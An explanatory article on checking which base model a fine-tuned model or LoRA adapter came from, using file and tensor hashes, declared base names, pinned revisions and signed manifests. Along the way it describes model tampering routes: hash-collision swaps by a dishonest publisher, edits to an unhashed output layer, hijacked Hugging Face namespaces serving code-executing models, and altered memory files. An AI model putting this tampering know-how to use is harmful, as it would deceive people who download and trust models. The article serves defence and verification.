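# Verifying the base of a fine-tuned model with checkpoint hashes and tokenizer checks

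## What a fine-tuned model is made of, and what there is to verify

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on new data, usually to give it a skill, a style or knowledge of some field. Training starts from the weights of the existing model, called the base model, which are the numbers it learned in earlier training. The resulting model is called a derivative. People publish derivatives on public sites, mainly Hugging Face's Hub, and normally state the base there, often only as a name in a text file. Verifying the base means checking that name against file contents, using cryptographic hashes of the base's files, the tokenizer that turns text into numbers, and the dimensions of the derivative's matrices.

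A fine-tuned model's base is a specific version of a model, not a model family, and it can itself be a fine-tune of another model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a chat model with about eight billion weights, which Meta released on July 23, 2024, according to NVIDIA's *llama 3 1 8b instruct nemo*. It is a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B and the base for thousands of other models.

An adapter is a small file of extra matrices that software adds to a base model's weights. A reader who downloads one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has reason to check that it belongs to that model. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) describes an adapter listed under Llama 3.1 whose configuration file names Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the previous version. A careful reader could have noticed this from the repository's title, Blackroot's *Llama-3-8B-Abomination-LORA*. But when the same researchers searched the Hub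 for adapters to two particular bases, 41 of the 62 that loaded named some other base.

### The files

A repository on the Hub is a folder with a version history. Meta's model has many re-uploads, and the listing of one of them, NousResearch's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, shows what a base consists of:

| File | Size | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 855 bytes | the architecture: number of layers, matrix dimensions, vocabulary size |
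| four files named model-0000*n*-of-00004.safetensors | 4.98, 5.00, 4.92 and 1.17 GB | the weights |
| model.safetensors.index.json | 24 kB | a directory of which matrix is in which file |
| tokenizer.json | 9.09 MB | the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text |
| tokenizer_config.json, special_tokens_map.json | 50.9 kB, 296 bytes | tokenizer settings and special tokens |
| generation_config.json | 184 bytes | default settings for producing text |

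The weights and configuration together make up the checkpoint, and each of the four large files is a shard of it. Safetensors is a format for storing named arrays of numbers. A config.json from a derivative on Hugging Face lists 32 layers for this architecture, a hidden size of 4,096, a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, and a number format that uses two bytes per weight. Eight billion weights at two bytes each take up 16 GB, which is the total size of the shards.

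The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with an integer, its token ID. The model receives only the IDs and uses each one to look up a row in its embedding matrix. If a different tokenizer gives the same piece a different ID, the model looks up the wrong row, as if the text contained a different piece, and no error message appears.

File names and sizes do little to distinguish one base from another. In two listings from a mirror site, PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct Files* and *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Files*, the shards have the same four names and the same rounded sizes. The config.json files differ, at 654 bytes for Llama 3 and 813 bytes for Llama 3.1. But the config.json in the NousResearch copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is 855 bytes, so two repositories with the same model name hold different configuration files. Anyone who wants to compare a download with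 the base first has to decide which copy to use as the reference.

An adapter's repository contains much less. Blackroot's has a 726-byte adapter_config.json, a 671 MB weights file, a README and no tokenizer files, though some other adapters include them. The configuration file names the declared base in a field called base_model_name_or_path and has a second field, revision, for the exact version. Both fields are optional. According to *PEFT checkpoint format*, Hugging Face's manual for its adapter library, a loadable configuration needs only the adapter's type and the list of layers it modifies. The manual recommends adding the base's name, mainly to help other people, and the revision is null in its own examples. A name without a revision points to a repository, whose owner can replace the files in it.

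### What an adapter adds

The adapters in question use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to avoid storing a full copy of a large model for every task. Take one weight matrix *W* of the base, with *d* rows and *k* columns. Training leaves *W* frozen and learns two thin matrices instead: *B*, with *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A*, with *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, the rank, is far smaller than *d* or *k*. The product *BA* has *d* rows and *k* columns again, so software can add it to *W*:

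*W′* = *W* + *sBA*

Here *s* is a single number that scales the change. *B* starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like its base when training begins.

In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the matrix that computes the attention queries is 4,096 by 4,096 and has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 16, *A* and *B* have 65,536 entries each, and together they have less than one per cent as many entries as the full matrix.

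Hu and colleagues set *s* = α/*r*, where the trainer chooses the constant α. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argued that dividing by *r* shrinks the gradients too much as the rank grows, so learning slows and the extra rank doesn't help. He proved that, in the limit of large *r*, only a factor proportional to 1/√*r* keeps both the adapter's outputs and its gradients at a steady size. He then fine-tuned Llama 2 at ranks from 4 to 2,048. With the original scale, the runs ended at about the same loss at every rank, while with *s* = α/√*r* the higher ranks did better.

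Both scales are in use, and the use_rslora setting in the configuration file determines which one applies, as Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation explains. With α = 32 and *r* = 16, the original rule gives *s* = 2 and the rank-stabilized rule gives *s* = 8, so the same two matrices produce a change four times as large under the second rule. The weights file alone therefore doesn't determine what an adapter does to a model. This matters for verification because someone could alter the result by editing one line of the configuration file.

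The adapter file is of no use on its own because the formula includes *W*, which the file does not contain. The file contains a series of *A* and *B* matrices, and their names, such as "layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A.weight", show where each one attaches. Hu and colleagues shrank a GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB in this way, but noted that running the result still requires the 350 GB model.

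Whoever loads the adapter supplies the base weights *W*, and the addition works for any *W* with the right dimensions. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same architecture at this size, so an adapter for one loads onto the other without an error and produces weights that nobody trained.

There are two complications. First, the modules_to_save setting lets a trainer retrain some layers in full and save them with the low-rank matrices. If these are the input embedding and the output layer, the file contains matrices with one row per token ID, and a verifier can compare their shapes with the base's vocabulary. Second, some methods of initializing the training alter *W* itself. LoRA-GA, for example, first subtracts a low-rank piece from the base's weights, and Hugging Face prescribes a special way of saving the adapter afterwards. If a publisher skips that step, the adapter fits a modified base that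 exists only on the publisher's machine, even if the publisher declared the original base honestly.

### Derivatives that carry their own weights

Other derivatives run without the base. A merged model is an ordinary checkpoint made by computing *W′* once for every layer and saving the result. It is as large as the base, and separating the two terms of the sum requires the adapter or the original *W*. (The Hub's "merge" label instead means a blend of two or more models.) Full fine-tuning trains every weight directly instead of using low-rank matrices, so the change contains as many numbers as the base. A quantized copy stores the model's weights at lower precision. For example, basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* offers a 4-bit file of 4.2 GB and an 8-bit file of 7.7 GB in place of the original 16 GB.

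Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four relations a model can have to its base (adapter, merge, quantized, and finetune) and explains that the site infers the relation unless the publisher sets it. This inference can be wrong. For example, the page for basecompute's quantized files lists them under "Finetuned", along with more than 2,800 other models.

An adapter's user has to fetch the base separately and can therefore examine that file directly, but the adapter contains no copy of the base's weights to compare it with. A merged model, a full fine-tune or a quantized copy contains a full set of weights derived from the base's, but the values and files are different, and the original base isn't included.

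### Hash functions

A cryptographic hash function computes a short string of fixed length, the digest, from a file of any length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same digest. Changing a single bit anywhere in a 5 GB shard flips about half of the digest's bits, leaving no visible relation to the old one. Two people can therefore check whether their copies of a large file match by comparing 64 characters.

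positron-ai's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, another re-upload of Meta's model, prints such digests for all four shards. The first begins with 2b1879f3 and the second with 09d433f6. The page also claims that the files are byte-identical to one particular saved version of Meta's repository. That is the publisher's word, but the digests make it easy to test: anyone with access to Meta's files can run SHA-256 over them and compare.

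There are more possible files than digests, so some different files must share a digest. The method is secure only if such files are hard to find. In a second-preimage attack, the attacker has to find a different file with the same digest as a given one, such as Meta's published first shard. For a sound hash function with *n* bits of output, this takes about 2^*n* attempts. In a collision attack, the attacker can choose both files, and any matching pair will do, so it takes only about 2^(*n*/2) attempts. For the same reason, a modest crowd is likely to include two people who share a birthday, but much less likely to include someone who shares yours.

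For SHA-256, both numbers are too large for either attack to be feasible, and nobody has publicly shown one. The distinction still matters for older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced collisions but no practical second preimages. An outsider who wants to pass off a doctored file as Meta's existing shard needs a second preimage, but a dishonest publisher needs only a collision. The publisher could prepare a harmless checkpoint and a harmful one with the same digest, let reviewers approve the harmless one, then replace it with the harmful one.

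A digest doesn't measure similarity. A checkpoint with one altered weight fails to match the original, just as an unrelated file would. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the weights differ. For example, adapter files come in the safetensors format or an older one, and Hugging Face describes the two as interchangeable because they store the same matrices. Saving an adapter in the other format changes its digest but not its weights. Nor does a digest show who vouched for a file, since anyone can compute one. That requires a cryptographic signature, which the signer makes with a private key.

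### Three questions

The reader with the downloaded adapter asked one thing, whether it is really for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. There are three questions in that:

1. Is this copy of the base byte-identical to the reference copy?
2. Does the derivative fit that base and use the same token IDs?
3. Did someone in fact train the derivative from that base?

Identity (question 1) concerns only the base, but the result matters to the adapter's user because *W* comes from that copy of the base. Fit concerns shapes and vocabularies, and many bases can fit the same adapter equally well. Ancestry concerns what was on the trainer's machine when training began.

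A derivative can pass two of these and fail the third. For example, someone may load Blackroot's adapter onto a perfect copy of Llama 3.1. The shapes match, and the adapter passed the tokenizer check that Aharon and colleagues ran. But this is a textbook case of a wrong base, since everyone concludes that the adapter descends from Llama 3. Even here, the evidence of ancestry is the declared base and the repository's title, both of which the publisher typed.

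A model can also have the claimed ancestry even though it wasn't trained on identical base weights. People often train adapters on a quantized base to save memory, then publish them for use with the full-precision model. Most users would accept an adapter trained on a quantized Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a true derivative of that model, although training never used the full-precision reference weights. Identity fails if a single bit differs, while ancestry leaves room for judgement about how much a base can change and still count as the same base. Checks on file contents answer some of the three questions better than others.

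## Hashing the base checkpoint

Hashing shows whether a downloaded base model is byte-identical to a reference copy. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the files. All the weights files belong in the check, and so does config.json, because the same weights compute something else under different settings. Llama 3.1's configuration, for example, contains a setting for long texts that Llama 3's lacks.
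2. Hash each file from its first byte to its last.
3. Combine the digests in a fixed order, usually alphabetical by file name, and hash the result.
4. Compare the final digest with a reference that arrived by another route.

If *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the digests of the individual files, the third step computes

*D* = SHA-256(*name*₁ ‖ *d*₁ ‖ *name*₂ ‖ *d*₂ ‖ …)

where ‖ means joining end to end. Two people get the same *D* only if they agree on the order, on whether to include the names, and on whether to write each digest as 32 raw bytes or as 64 characters of text. It is tempting to skip the individual digests and hash the files' contents as one long stream. But then moving the last bytes of one file to the start of the next leaves the stream, and so the digest, unchanged.

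The fourth step is easy to get wrong because the digests that positron-ai publishes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are in the README of the same repository as the shards. Anyone who could replace the shards could also replace the README, but could not change a digest in a published paper, on another account's page, or in the verifier's own notes from an earlier download.

### Files, manifests and tensors

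File digests are the easiest to get because the Hub already displays them. It stores large files with Git LFS, which keeps only a short text pointer in the version history, containing the file's SHA-256 digest and size. The digest appears on the file's page, so a verifier can compare files in two repositories without downloading them. The verifier still has to hash the local copy, since a file can change during download or on disk.

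A manifest lists files with the digest of each. The positron-ai table of four shards is a small manifest, although it omits the configuration and tokenizer files, which the page also describes as byte-identical to Meta's. A complete manifest reveals missing and extra files as well as altered ones, and a single digest of the manifest then identifies the entire folder. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), a study of how the internals of language models develop during training, condensed 1,219 result files into one digest this way, using MD5, which is good enough to detect accidental damage. A publisher can also sign the manifest.

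Git provides something close to a manifest. It gives each version of a repository a 40-digit identifier, computed with SHA-1 from the names and contents of all the files, with pointers in place of the large files. positron-ai lists the identifier of the version it copied from Meta's repository, which begins 0e9e39f2. A trainer who puts this identifier in the revision field of an adapter's configuration specifies the whole base, including the tokenizer. But the identifier also depends on the author, the date and the earlier history, so two mirrors with identical files can have different identifiers.

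Tensor digests don't depend on how the weights are split into files. A tensor is one named array of numbers in a weights file, such as the query matrix of one layer. The verifier hashes each tensor's name, number format, dimensions and raw values, then sorts the hashes by tensor name and combines them. This takes more work than hashing whole files because software has to read each file's structure first. The Hub also doesn't display tensor digests to compare with. But a mismatch shows which tensors differ, while a file digest can only narrow the difference to a 5 GB shard.

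### A published recipe and its gaps

Aharon and colleagues published a digest for each of the two bases in their audit so others could confirm they had the same checkpoint. They computed each digest using SHA-256 over config.json and the first three safetensors shards. The digests are e3622c38fbff0f8d for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ee38818a6b9e1d30 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

The paper does not specify how to combine the four files. Hashing their joined contents, their digests joined as raw bytes, or their digests joined as text produces three different digests. A verifier who tries one of these and gets a mismatch can't tell whether the base or the method is wrong. The released code may show which method was used, but a digest should come with enough instructions to recompute it.

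A verifier also needs the right copy of config.json. The researchers audited against the NousResearch re-upload, whose config.json is 42 bytes longer than the one PaddleNLP lists. Even if the weights are identical, the recipe gives the two copies of the model different digests, because it combines the configuration and the weights in one digest. Such differences can be as trivial as an extra space or the version number that software often writes into config.json. With separate digests for the configuration and the shards, the verifier would see that only config.json differs, and could read that small text file to find out how.

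The more serious gap is that the recipe covers only three of the four weight shards NousResearch lists. A repository's index file records which shard holds each tensor. In the index file for another four-shard Llama 3 model of this size on Hugging Face, the input embedding is in the first shard and the output layer, lm_head, is in the fourth. The file gives a total size of 16,060,522,496 bytes, or 8,030,261,248 weights at two bytes each.

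The file sizes make the same layout almost certain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The output layer is a 128,256 by 4,096 matrix that takes up 1.05 GB, and the fourth shard is 1.17 GB. The remaining 0.12 GB is the size of one 4,096 by 14,336 matrix from a feed-forward layer, the part of each block that follows attention. This matrix presumably comes from the last block, since software normally fills the shards in order. These unhashed tensors make up about seven per cent of the model.

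That seven per cent is an awkward part to leave out because it includes the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The layer has one row per token. Someone could edit a row so that the model avoids or overuses a word, or could fine-tune the whole layer, and the digest would still be e3622c38fbff0f8d. Including the fourth shard would increase the amount of data hashed by only about eight per cent.

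How much of the base the recipe covers depends on how the checkpoint is split into shards. It would cover every weight if there were three shards, and a tenth of the weights if there were thirty equal ones.

### How strong 16 digits are

A hexadecimal digit represents four bits, so the 16 published digits give 64 of SHA-256's 256 bits. That is plenty to guard against accidental matches between different checkpoints. Among *n* different checkpoints there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches in those 64 bits with probability 1/2^64. For a million checkpoints, the chance of any accidental match is about one in 37 million.

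Against a deliberate attack, the numbers are much smaller than for the full digest:

| | 64 bits | 256 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Second preimage (another file that matches an existing one) | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 trials | 2^256 trials |
| Collision (two matching files, both the attacker's choice) | 2^32, about 4.3 billion trials | 2^128 trials |

An attacker can run each trial without rehashing all 15 GB. SHA-256 reads its input in 64-byte blocks and carries a small internal state from one block to the next, so the attacker can hash everything up to the last few blocks once, save the state, and then vary only the end. Choosing whether to flip the lowest bit in each of the last 64 weights gives 2^64 variants of a checkpoint, and no user would notice a difference in the model's behaviour.

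One modern graphics card can run roughly ten billion trials a second. At that rate, an attacker finds a collision in less than a second. Finding a second preimage takes about 58 years on one card, or three weeks on a thousand. The thousand-card attack is expensive, but a government or a large company could pay for it.

An outsider imitating Meta's checkpoint needs the larger of these amounts of computation, while a dishonest publisher of a new base needs only the smaller. A 16-digit digest therefore gives the public almost no protection against such a publisher. Aharon and colleagues likewise recorded only the first 16 digits of the digest for each adapter they examined. Those digits show whether an owner has since updated the file, but they would not stop an owner who had planned a substitution from the start.

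An attacker targeting the Llama recipe would not need to do any of this, because changing the fourth shard takes no trials. Hashing every shard and printing all 64 digits would easily fix both weaknesses.

### What ordinary changes do to a digest

People often rename, convert and repackage checkpoints, mostly for good reasons. Whether these changes alter a digest depends on what the verifier hashed. In this table, a tensor digest covers the tensor's name, number format, dimensions and values.

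| Operation | File digests | Tensor digests | Weights as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming the files | unchanged, but a combined digest that includes names changes | unchanged | unchanged |
| Re-sharding | change | unchanged | unchanged |
| Converting bf16 to fp32 | change | change, unless the verifier converts back first | unchanged |
| Quantization | change | change for each quantized tensor | slightly different in those tensors |
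| Merging an adapter | change for each shard with a modified matrix | change for each modified matrix | different in those matrices |
| Changing one weight | change for one shard | change for one tensor | one number differs |

Re-sharding splits the same tensors into files of different sizes. Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, the record of one upload to the Hub, shows a model in four shards whose sizes differ from those in the Llama repositories. Two are 5.35 GB and 4.36 GB. The last is 1,050,673,279 bytes, exactly 127 more than the output layer of an eight-billion-weight Llama model. Those 127 bytes are just enough for the header at the start of every safetensors file, so that shard must contain only the output layer. All the file digests differ from positron-ai's, but they would differ even if every weight were the same, so only comparing the tensors could show whether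 the weights match.

Converting a checkpoint from bf16 to fp32 changes every digest but doesn't change the value of any weight. The usual format for published weights, bf16, uses two bytes, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The four-byte format fp32 has the same sign and exponent but 23 bits for the fraction, so the conversion just appends sixteen zero bits to each weight. The files double in size, and a verifier can drop the zeros to recover the original bytes. The other common two-byte format, fp16, has only five bits for the exponent, so converting from bf16 to fp16 can make very small weights lose precision or become zero, and converting back doesn't restore them.

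Quantization discards information, but often only in some of a model's tensors. *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct — FP4 for Mila* describes a copy that stores most of the matrices at four bits per weight, packed two to a byte, with one scaling factor for every group of 128 weights. The input embedding, the output layer and the small normalization vectors remain in bf16. If the publisher copied these unchanged from Meta's checkpoint, their tensor digests still match the base, but no file digest does.

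Merging an adapter also leaves some tensors unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 291 tensors, and Aharon and colleagues count 224 matrices that a LoRA adapter normally targets. A merge that modifies all 224 still leaves 67 tensors unchanged if the publisher saves the result in the original number format. These unchanged tensors can serve as evidence that the model descends from the base, which a file digest can never provide.

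### Mirrors and re-uploads

Meta restricts access to its own repository, so some people download the base from someone else's re-upload. They can sort these copies quickly using the digests on the Hub. For example, the repository name in Hugging Face's *metallama3.1 / model-00001-of-00004.safetensors* mentions neither the model's size nor the word Instruct, but the file's digest matches the one positron-ai lists for the first shard of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

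Other re-uploads agree in the same way. On Hugging Face, *Llama-3.1-8B / model-00001-of-00004.safetensors* and *llama3.1_8B / model-00001-of-00004.safetensors* come from different accounts, and both offer the base model Meta used to make the Instruct version. Re-uploads of the older Llama-3-8B include *llama-3-8b / model-00001-of-00004.safetensors* and *Meta-Llama-3-8B-hf / model-00001-of-00004.safetensors*. *llama31 / model-00001-of-00004.safetensors* appears to be a fine-tune, since its uploader noted that it was "Trained with Unsloth", a popular fine-tuning library.

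| Model | First shard's digest begins | Accounts with this file |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2b1879f3 | positron-ai, Sudipta1995 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | f8b9704a | DSRIT, UmmeHani2000 |
| Llama-3-8B | f2c14410 | danielhanchen, Undi95 |
| Fine-tune in "llama31" | ff71a553 | Erland |

The Hub lists all of these files with the same name and the same rounded size, 4.98 GB, but the digests distinguish them. One of the two Llama-3-8B uploads has the message "Upload LlamaForCausalLM", which Hugging Face's library writes by default when it saves a model loaded into memory. The other is a plain folder upload. Apparently, loading the model and saving it again reproduced the shard byte for byte, so repackaging doesn't always change a digest.

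Two re-uploads with matching digests may both differ from Meta's original, because one uploader may have copied the file from the other, or both may have copied a faulty or doctored file from a third person. The comparison becomes convincing when one of the digests comes from Meta's own repository. Even then, a match on the first shard leaves the other three unchecked.

### The Pythia-2.8B incident

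A hash check can be useful even without a reference copy. Pythia is a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, which published checkpoints from many points in each model's training so that others could study how models develop. EleutherAI trained two versions of each model, a standard one on a large text collection called the Pile and a "deduped" one on the Pile without its duplicate documents.

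Xun set out to compare six sizes of Pythia at eight training steps each, from step 1,000 to step 143,000, and hashed the weights before using them. Xun didn't have a list of correct digests, but training keeps changing a model's weights, so no two steps of the same model should have the same digest. For Pythia-2.8B, however, files with different step labels contained byte-identical weights.

All those files had the right size and loaded without an error, so the usual checks would have missed the problem. Anyone using them to study training over time would have measured the same model repeatedly and found no change. Xun discarded the affected records and switched to an unaffected version of the repository.

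Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, had meanwhile traced the history of these files. EleutherAI had published five generations of the model under different names. The first two show no problems. In the third, every checkpoint of both the standard and deduped versions is a copy of one final checkpoint from the earlier generations. In the fourth, the standard version has the same weights at every step, and these are very close, but not identical, to the final weights of the deduped model.

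The standard version of the fifth generation, in the repository pythia-2.8b, has two different faults. Its weights are stored in several file formats, and the two single-file formats, model.safetensors and pytorch_model.bin, have the same fault as the fourth generation. Hugging Face's *Adding `safetensors` variant of this model* records that an automatic converter added model.safetensors to this repository, which may be how a fault in one format reached the other.

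The sharded safetensors files differ from step to step, but each is a copy of the deduped model at the same step. These files would pass Xun's rule because their digests are all distinct, as they would be in a genuine training run. To catch this fault, a verifier also has to compare the standard repository with the deduped one and look for digests that match where they should differ. Anyone who used the shards to study the effect of duplicate documents would have compared the deduped model with itself.

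Xun presents Li's post as independent corroboration of the hash check. This seems fair for the detection itself, but Xun's account of the file formats cites the post, so it isn't a second reconstruction. Xun also cites issue 195 on EleutherAI's GitHub page, dated March 6, 2026, which reports identical PyTorch checkpoints from step 0 to step 6,300. Li's February 25 post mentions that EleutherAI was already repairing the files.

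### What a match or a mismatch proves

If the full SHA-256 digests of all the files match a trustworthy reference, the verifier has the same base, bit for bit, including the matrix *W* in the adapter's formula. A match does not show that the reference files are the model they are labeled as. For example, a perfect download of the Pythia shards would match the Hub's digests and still be the wrong model.

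A match provides no evidence about the adapter, however, which loads just as smoothly onto a verified copy of the wrong base.

A mismatch is harder to interpret, so it makes sense to trace its source. If only config.json differs, the verifier can compare the two versions. If the shards differ, tensor digests show whether someone only repackaged the same tensors. If some tensors also differ, the verifier can convert both copies to the same number format, subtract one from the other and check the size of the difference. This last step requires the reference weights, not just their digests.

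None of these outcomes rules out common ancestry. The fine-tune in "llama31" matches none of the three Llama models in the table, and we can't tell from its digest which one it started from.

Even repeating the same training can produce a mismatch. Li's post was mainly about a suspicion that EleutherAI had trained the deduped Pythia-2.8B on the wrong version of the Pile. Li tested this by resuming training from the published step-0 checkpoint on each version, using the original software. The original run had used 64 GPUs, while Li had at most 16. Computers round after each addition, so adding up the same training signals in a different grouping gives slightly different weights, and the differences build up. As a control, Li retrained a 70-million-weight Pythia on the data it was supposed to have been trained on. At step 2, the cosine similarity between the retrained and published weights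 was 1 to six decimal places (1 means the same direction), but by step 1,000 it had dropped to 0.933.

None of the runs reproduced the published weights exactly, so Li compared distances instead of digests. In the closest pair of runs for the 2.8B model, the standard Pile gave a similarity of 0.999994 and the deduped Pile 0.999992. The gap is tiny, but the standard Pile scored higher in every set of experiments that tried both. Li called the evidence convincing but not conclusive.

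## Linking the derivative to a base: declared names, signed manifests and training records

Hashing the base identifies the weights on the verifier's own disk. It does not show which weights the adapter was trained on, because the trainer used a separate copy on another computer.

To link an adapter to its base, someone has to state that the adapter with digest *a* came from the base with digest *b*, and others need a reason to believe it. Often the only evidence is the base's name in a configuration file. A signature proves who made the statement, and a record of the training run lets others recheck it.

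### The declared base

Training software typically fills in base_model_name_or_path, the field for the declared base, with the name or folder from which it loaded the model, so the entries vary a lot. These three come from public adapters on Hugging Face (the path is shortened):

| Declared base | Revision | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|---|
| `meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct` | null | Meta's repository, but not which version of its files |
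| `C:\Users\Administrator\…\models--meta-llama--Meta-Llama-3-8B\snapshots\1460c226…` | null | Meta's Llama-3-8B at one exact version |
| `unsloth/llama-3-8b-instruct-bnb-4bit` | none given | a 4-bit copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from another account |

The Windows path is the most precise of the three, even though a folder on someone's computer is useless to everyone else. Hugging Face's software caches downloaded models in folders named after the repository and the 40-digit Git identifier of the version. The trainer evidently loaded the base from there, and the whole path ended up in the configuration.

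The simplest check compares the declared base with the expected name, character by character, but it rejects many harmless aliases. The Windows path does not match "meta-llama/Meta-Llama-3-8B", although it contains that name in another form. An adapter that declares NousResearch's copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also fails when the check expects Meta's name. The adapter trained on the 4-bit copy fails too, even though most users would accept it for the full-precision model.

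Exact comparison also accepts false names, because the configuration is a text file and nothing in the format ties the name to the matrices. A publisher might copy the file from another adapter, or change "Llama-3" to "Llama-3.1" to attract users of the newer model.

A looser comparison could ignore the account name, capitalization and endings such as "bnb-4bit". This removes some false alarms, but it also accepts an upload from any account if the model name matches. If the rule also ignores "Instruct", it treats two different models as the same.

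It is better to look up the declared repository and compare its file digests with a reference. This check accepts a byte-identical mirror under any name and rejects an altered copy even if it has the right name. Quantized copies still need separate treatment. The lookup also returns the repository's current files, which may differ from those the trainer downloaded.

### Names that come to point at other files

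Programmers who use models through an online service have a similar problem. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a catalogue of poor programming practices, includes "No Model Version Pinning". A name such as gpt-4o can point to a new model whenever the provider updates it, while gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to one fixed version. A repository name with a null revision likewise doesn't identify a fixed version.

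A repository name can come to refer to different weights without any bad intent. The repository pythia-2.8b contained the wrong weights for a time, and EleutherAI set out to repair it. If an adapter was trained on the faulty files and published with a null revision, it would point to weights its trainer never used after the repair. The string comparison would still succeed, and the trainer would have declared the base honestly.

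Someone else can also take over a model's name. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains that a repository's owner can rename it or transfer it to another account. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that if the old account was then deleted, anyone could register its name and create a repository with the old model's name. Software that requested the model by name would then receive the new files.

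If the owner deletes the account, requests for its models fail until someone else takes the name, so users at least notice a problem. After a transfer, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. But if the old account is gone and a stranger registers its name, the redirect stops and the old name leads to the stranger's files, without users seeing any interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On each service they found models whose original account no longer existed. They registered one of the available account names and uploaded a model with hidden code, which gave them access to the machine that ran it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could take. They informed Google in February 2025, and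 Google began scanning daily for such models and blocking their deployment. In September 2025, the researchers wrote that the wider problem remained.

An adapter's declared base is a name of the same kind, so exact comparison would keep accepting it after a stranger took over the account. GitHub, a site for program code, reduces this risk by permanently retiring some old repository names when someone renames an account. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, one criterion is that a public repository was downloaded ("cloned") more than 100 times in the week before the change. A similar rule on the Hub would protect the names of popular bases but leave those of obscure ones free to take.

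Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, which means requesting an exact version by its Git identifier in the revision setting. If a stranger has put different files under the old name, the request fails instead of returning the wrong model, unless the stranger has found a second preimage for SHA-1. A branch name such as "main" doesn't give this protection because the owner can move it to new files.

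The researchers also advise keeping a private copy of important models. A copy also helps with verification, because a repository's identifier no longer leads to any files once the repository is gone. An adapter's configuration could avoid this dependence on the host by including SHA-256 digests of the base, but none of the three configurations above has a field for them.

Pinning a revision makes the claim about the base exact, but the claim can still be false if the trainer entered a revision of the wrong model.

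### OpenSSF Model Signing

A reader can't be sure who wrote the name of the base from the declaration alone, because anyone who gains control of the repository or runs a mirror of it can edit the configuration. A signature over the adapter's files lets the reader detect such edits.

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a signing program from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), developed with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Two months later, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented its file format as a standard. It works as follows:

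1. The program hashes every file in the model's folder and writes a manifest.
2. The signer provides a key. This can be a private key the signer already has, or a temporary one from Sigstore, a signing service that also belongs to OpenSSF.
3. The program signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they are.
4. The verifier's program checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares them with the manifest.

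Managing a private key for years is a burden, and anyone who steals it can sign anything. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how the service avoids this. The developer, or the automated system that trains the model, logs in with an existing account. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to the signature and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, where a company can spot a model that an insider signed in its name without permission. A proof of the log entry accompanies the model, and users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires.

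The verifier has to enter the expected signer's identity and the service that vouches for it. Otherwise, a stranger could sign a doctored model with their own account and it would pass the check.

The June 2025 format has no way to record a base's digest as an input to training. It contains the list of files with their digests, an optional annotations section, and the signature. The base would naturally go in an annotation, but Maruseac and colleagues marked that section "future support coming" and planned to add information such as training data sources and the model's version. Sigstore also described trusted records of how a model was made as a future step.

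In their launch announcement, Maruseac and colleagues listed pretrained models among the inputs to a new model and recommended checking a pretrained model's signature before using it. This protects the trainer from a doctored base, but the finished model's signature doesn't show whether the trainer made this check or which base passed it.

A publisher can partly link an adapter to its base with the existing format. An adapter's folder includes adapter_config.json, which names the base, so a signature over the folder also covers that declaration. If the trainer enters the full Git identifier as the revision, the signature covers a claim about one exact version. The trainer could also add a text file with the SHA-256 digests of the base's shards. The signature would reveal any change to this file, but the signing program would treat the digests as ordinary text, so the user would have to compare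 them with the base.

### A manifest for a component and its base

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, go further with a verifier that binds a component to its model. They study language models with a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up based on the input. They call the rest of the model the backbone. A publisher can distribute the memory as a separate file, much like an adapter, and someone could alter or replace it without changing the backbone, so checking only the backbone would miss the change.

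In one scheme, the producer signs a manifest that ties an approved version of the model to the digest of every shard and every separate memory file. The manifest also specifies which backbone version each memory file is meant for. Before loading anything, the verifier authenticates the manifest and recomputes the digests. It rejects the model if any file is missing, added or altered.

Fogel and colleagues tested the verifier on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. The verifier accepted the original and rejected a copy with altered memory, flagging exactly the six tensors they had changed. It presumably hashes individual tensors as well as shards, since a shard's digest couldn't show which tensors had changed.

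This is good evidence that the verifier detects altered files, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stores its memory inside the ordinary shards. The test therefore didn't cover the case most like an adapter on the wrong base, where both files are genuine but don't belong together.

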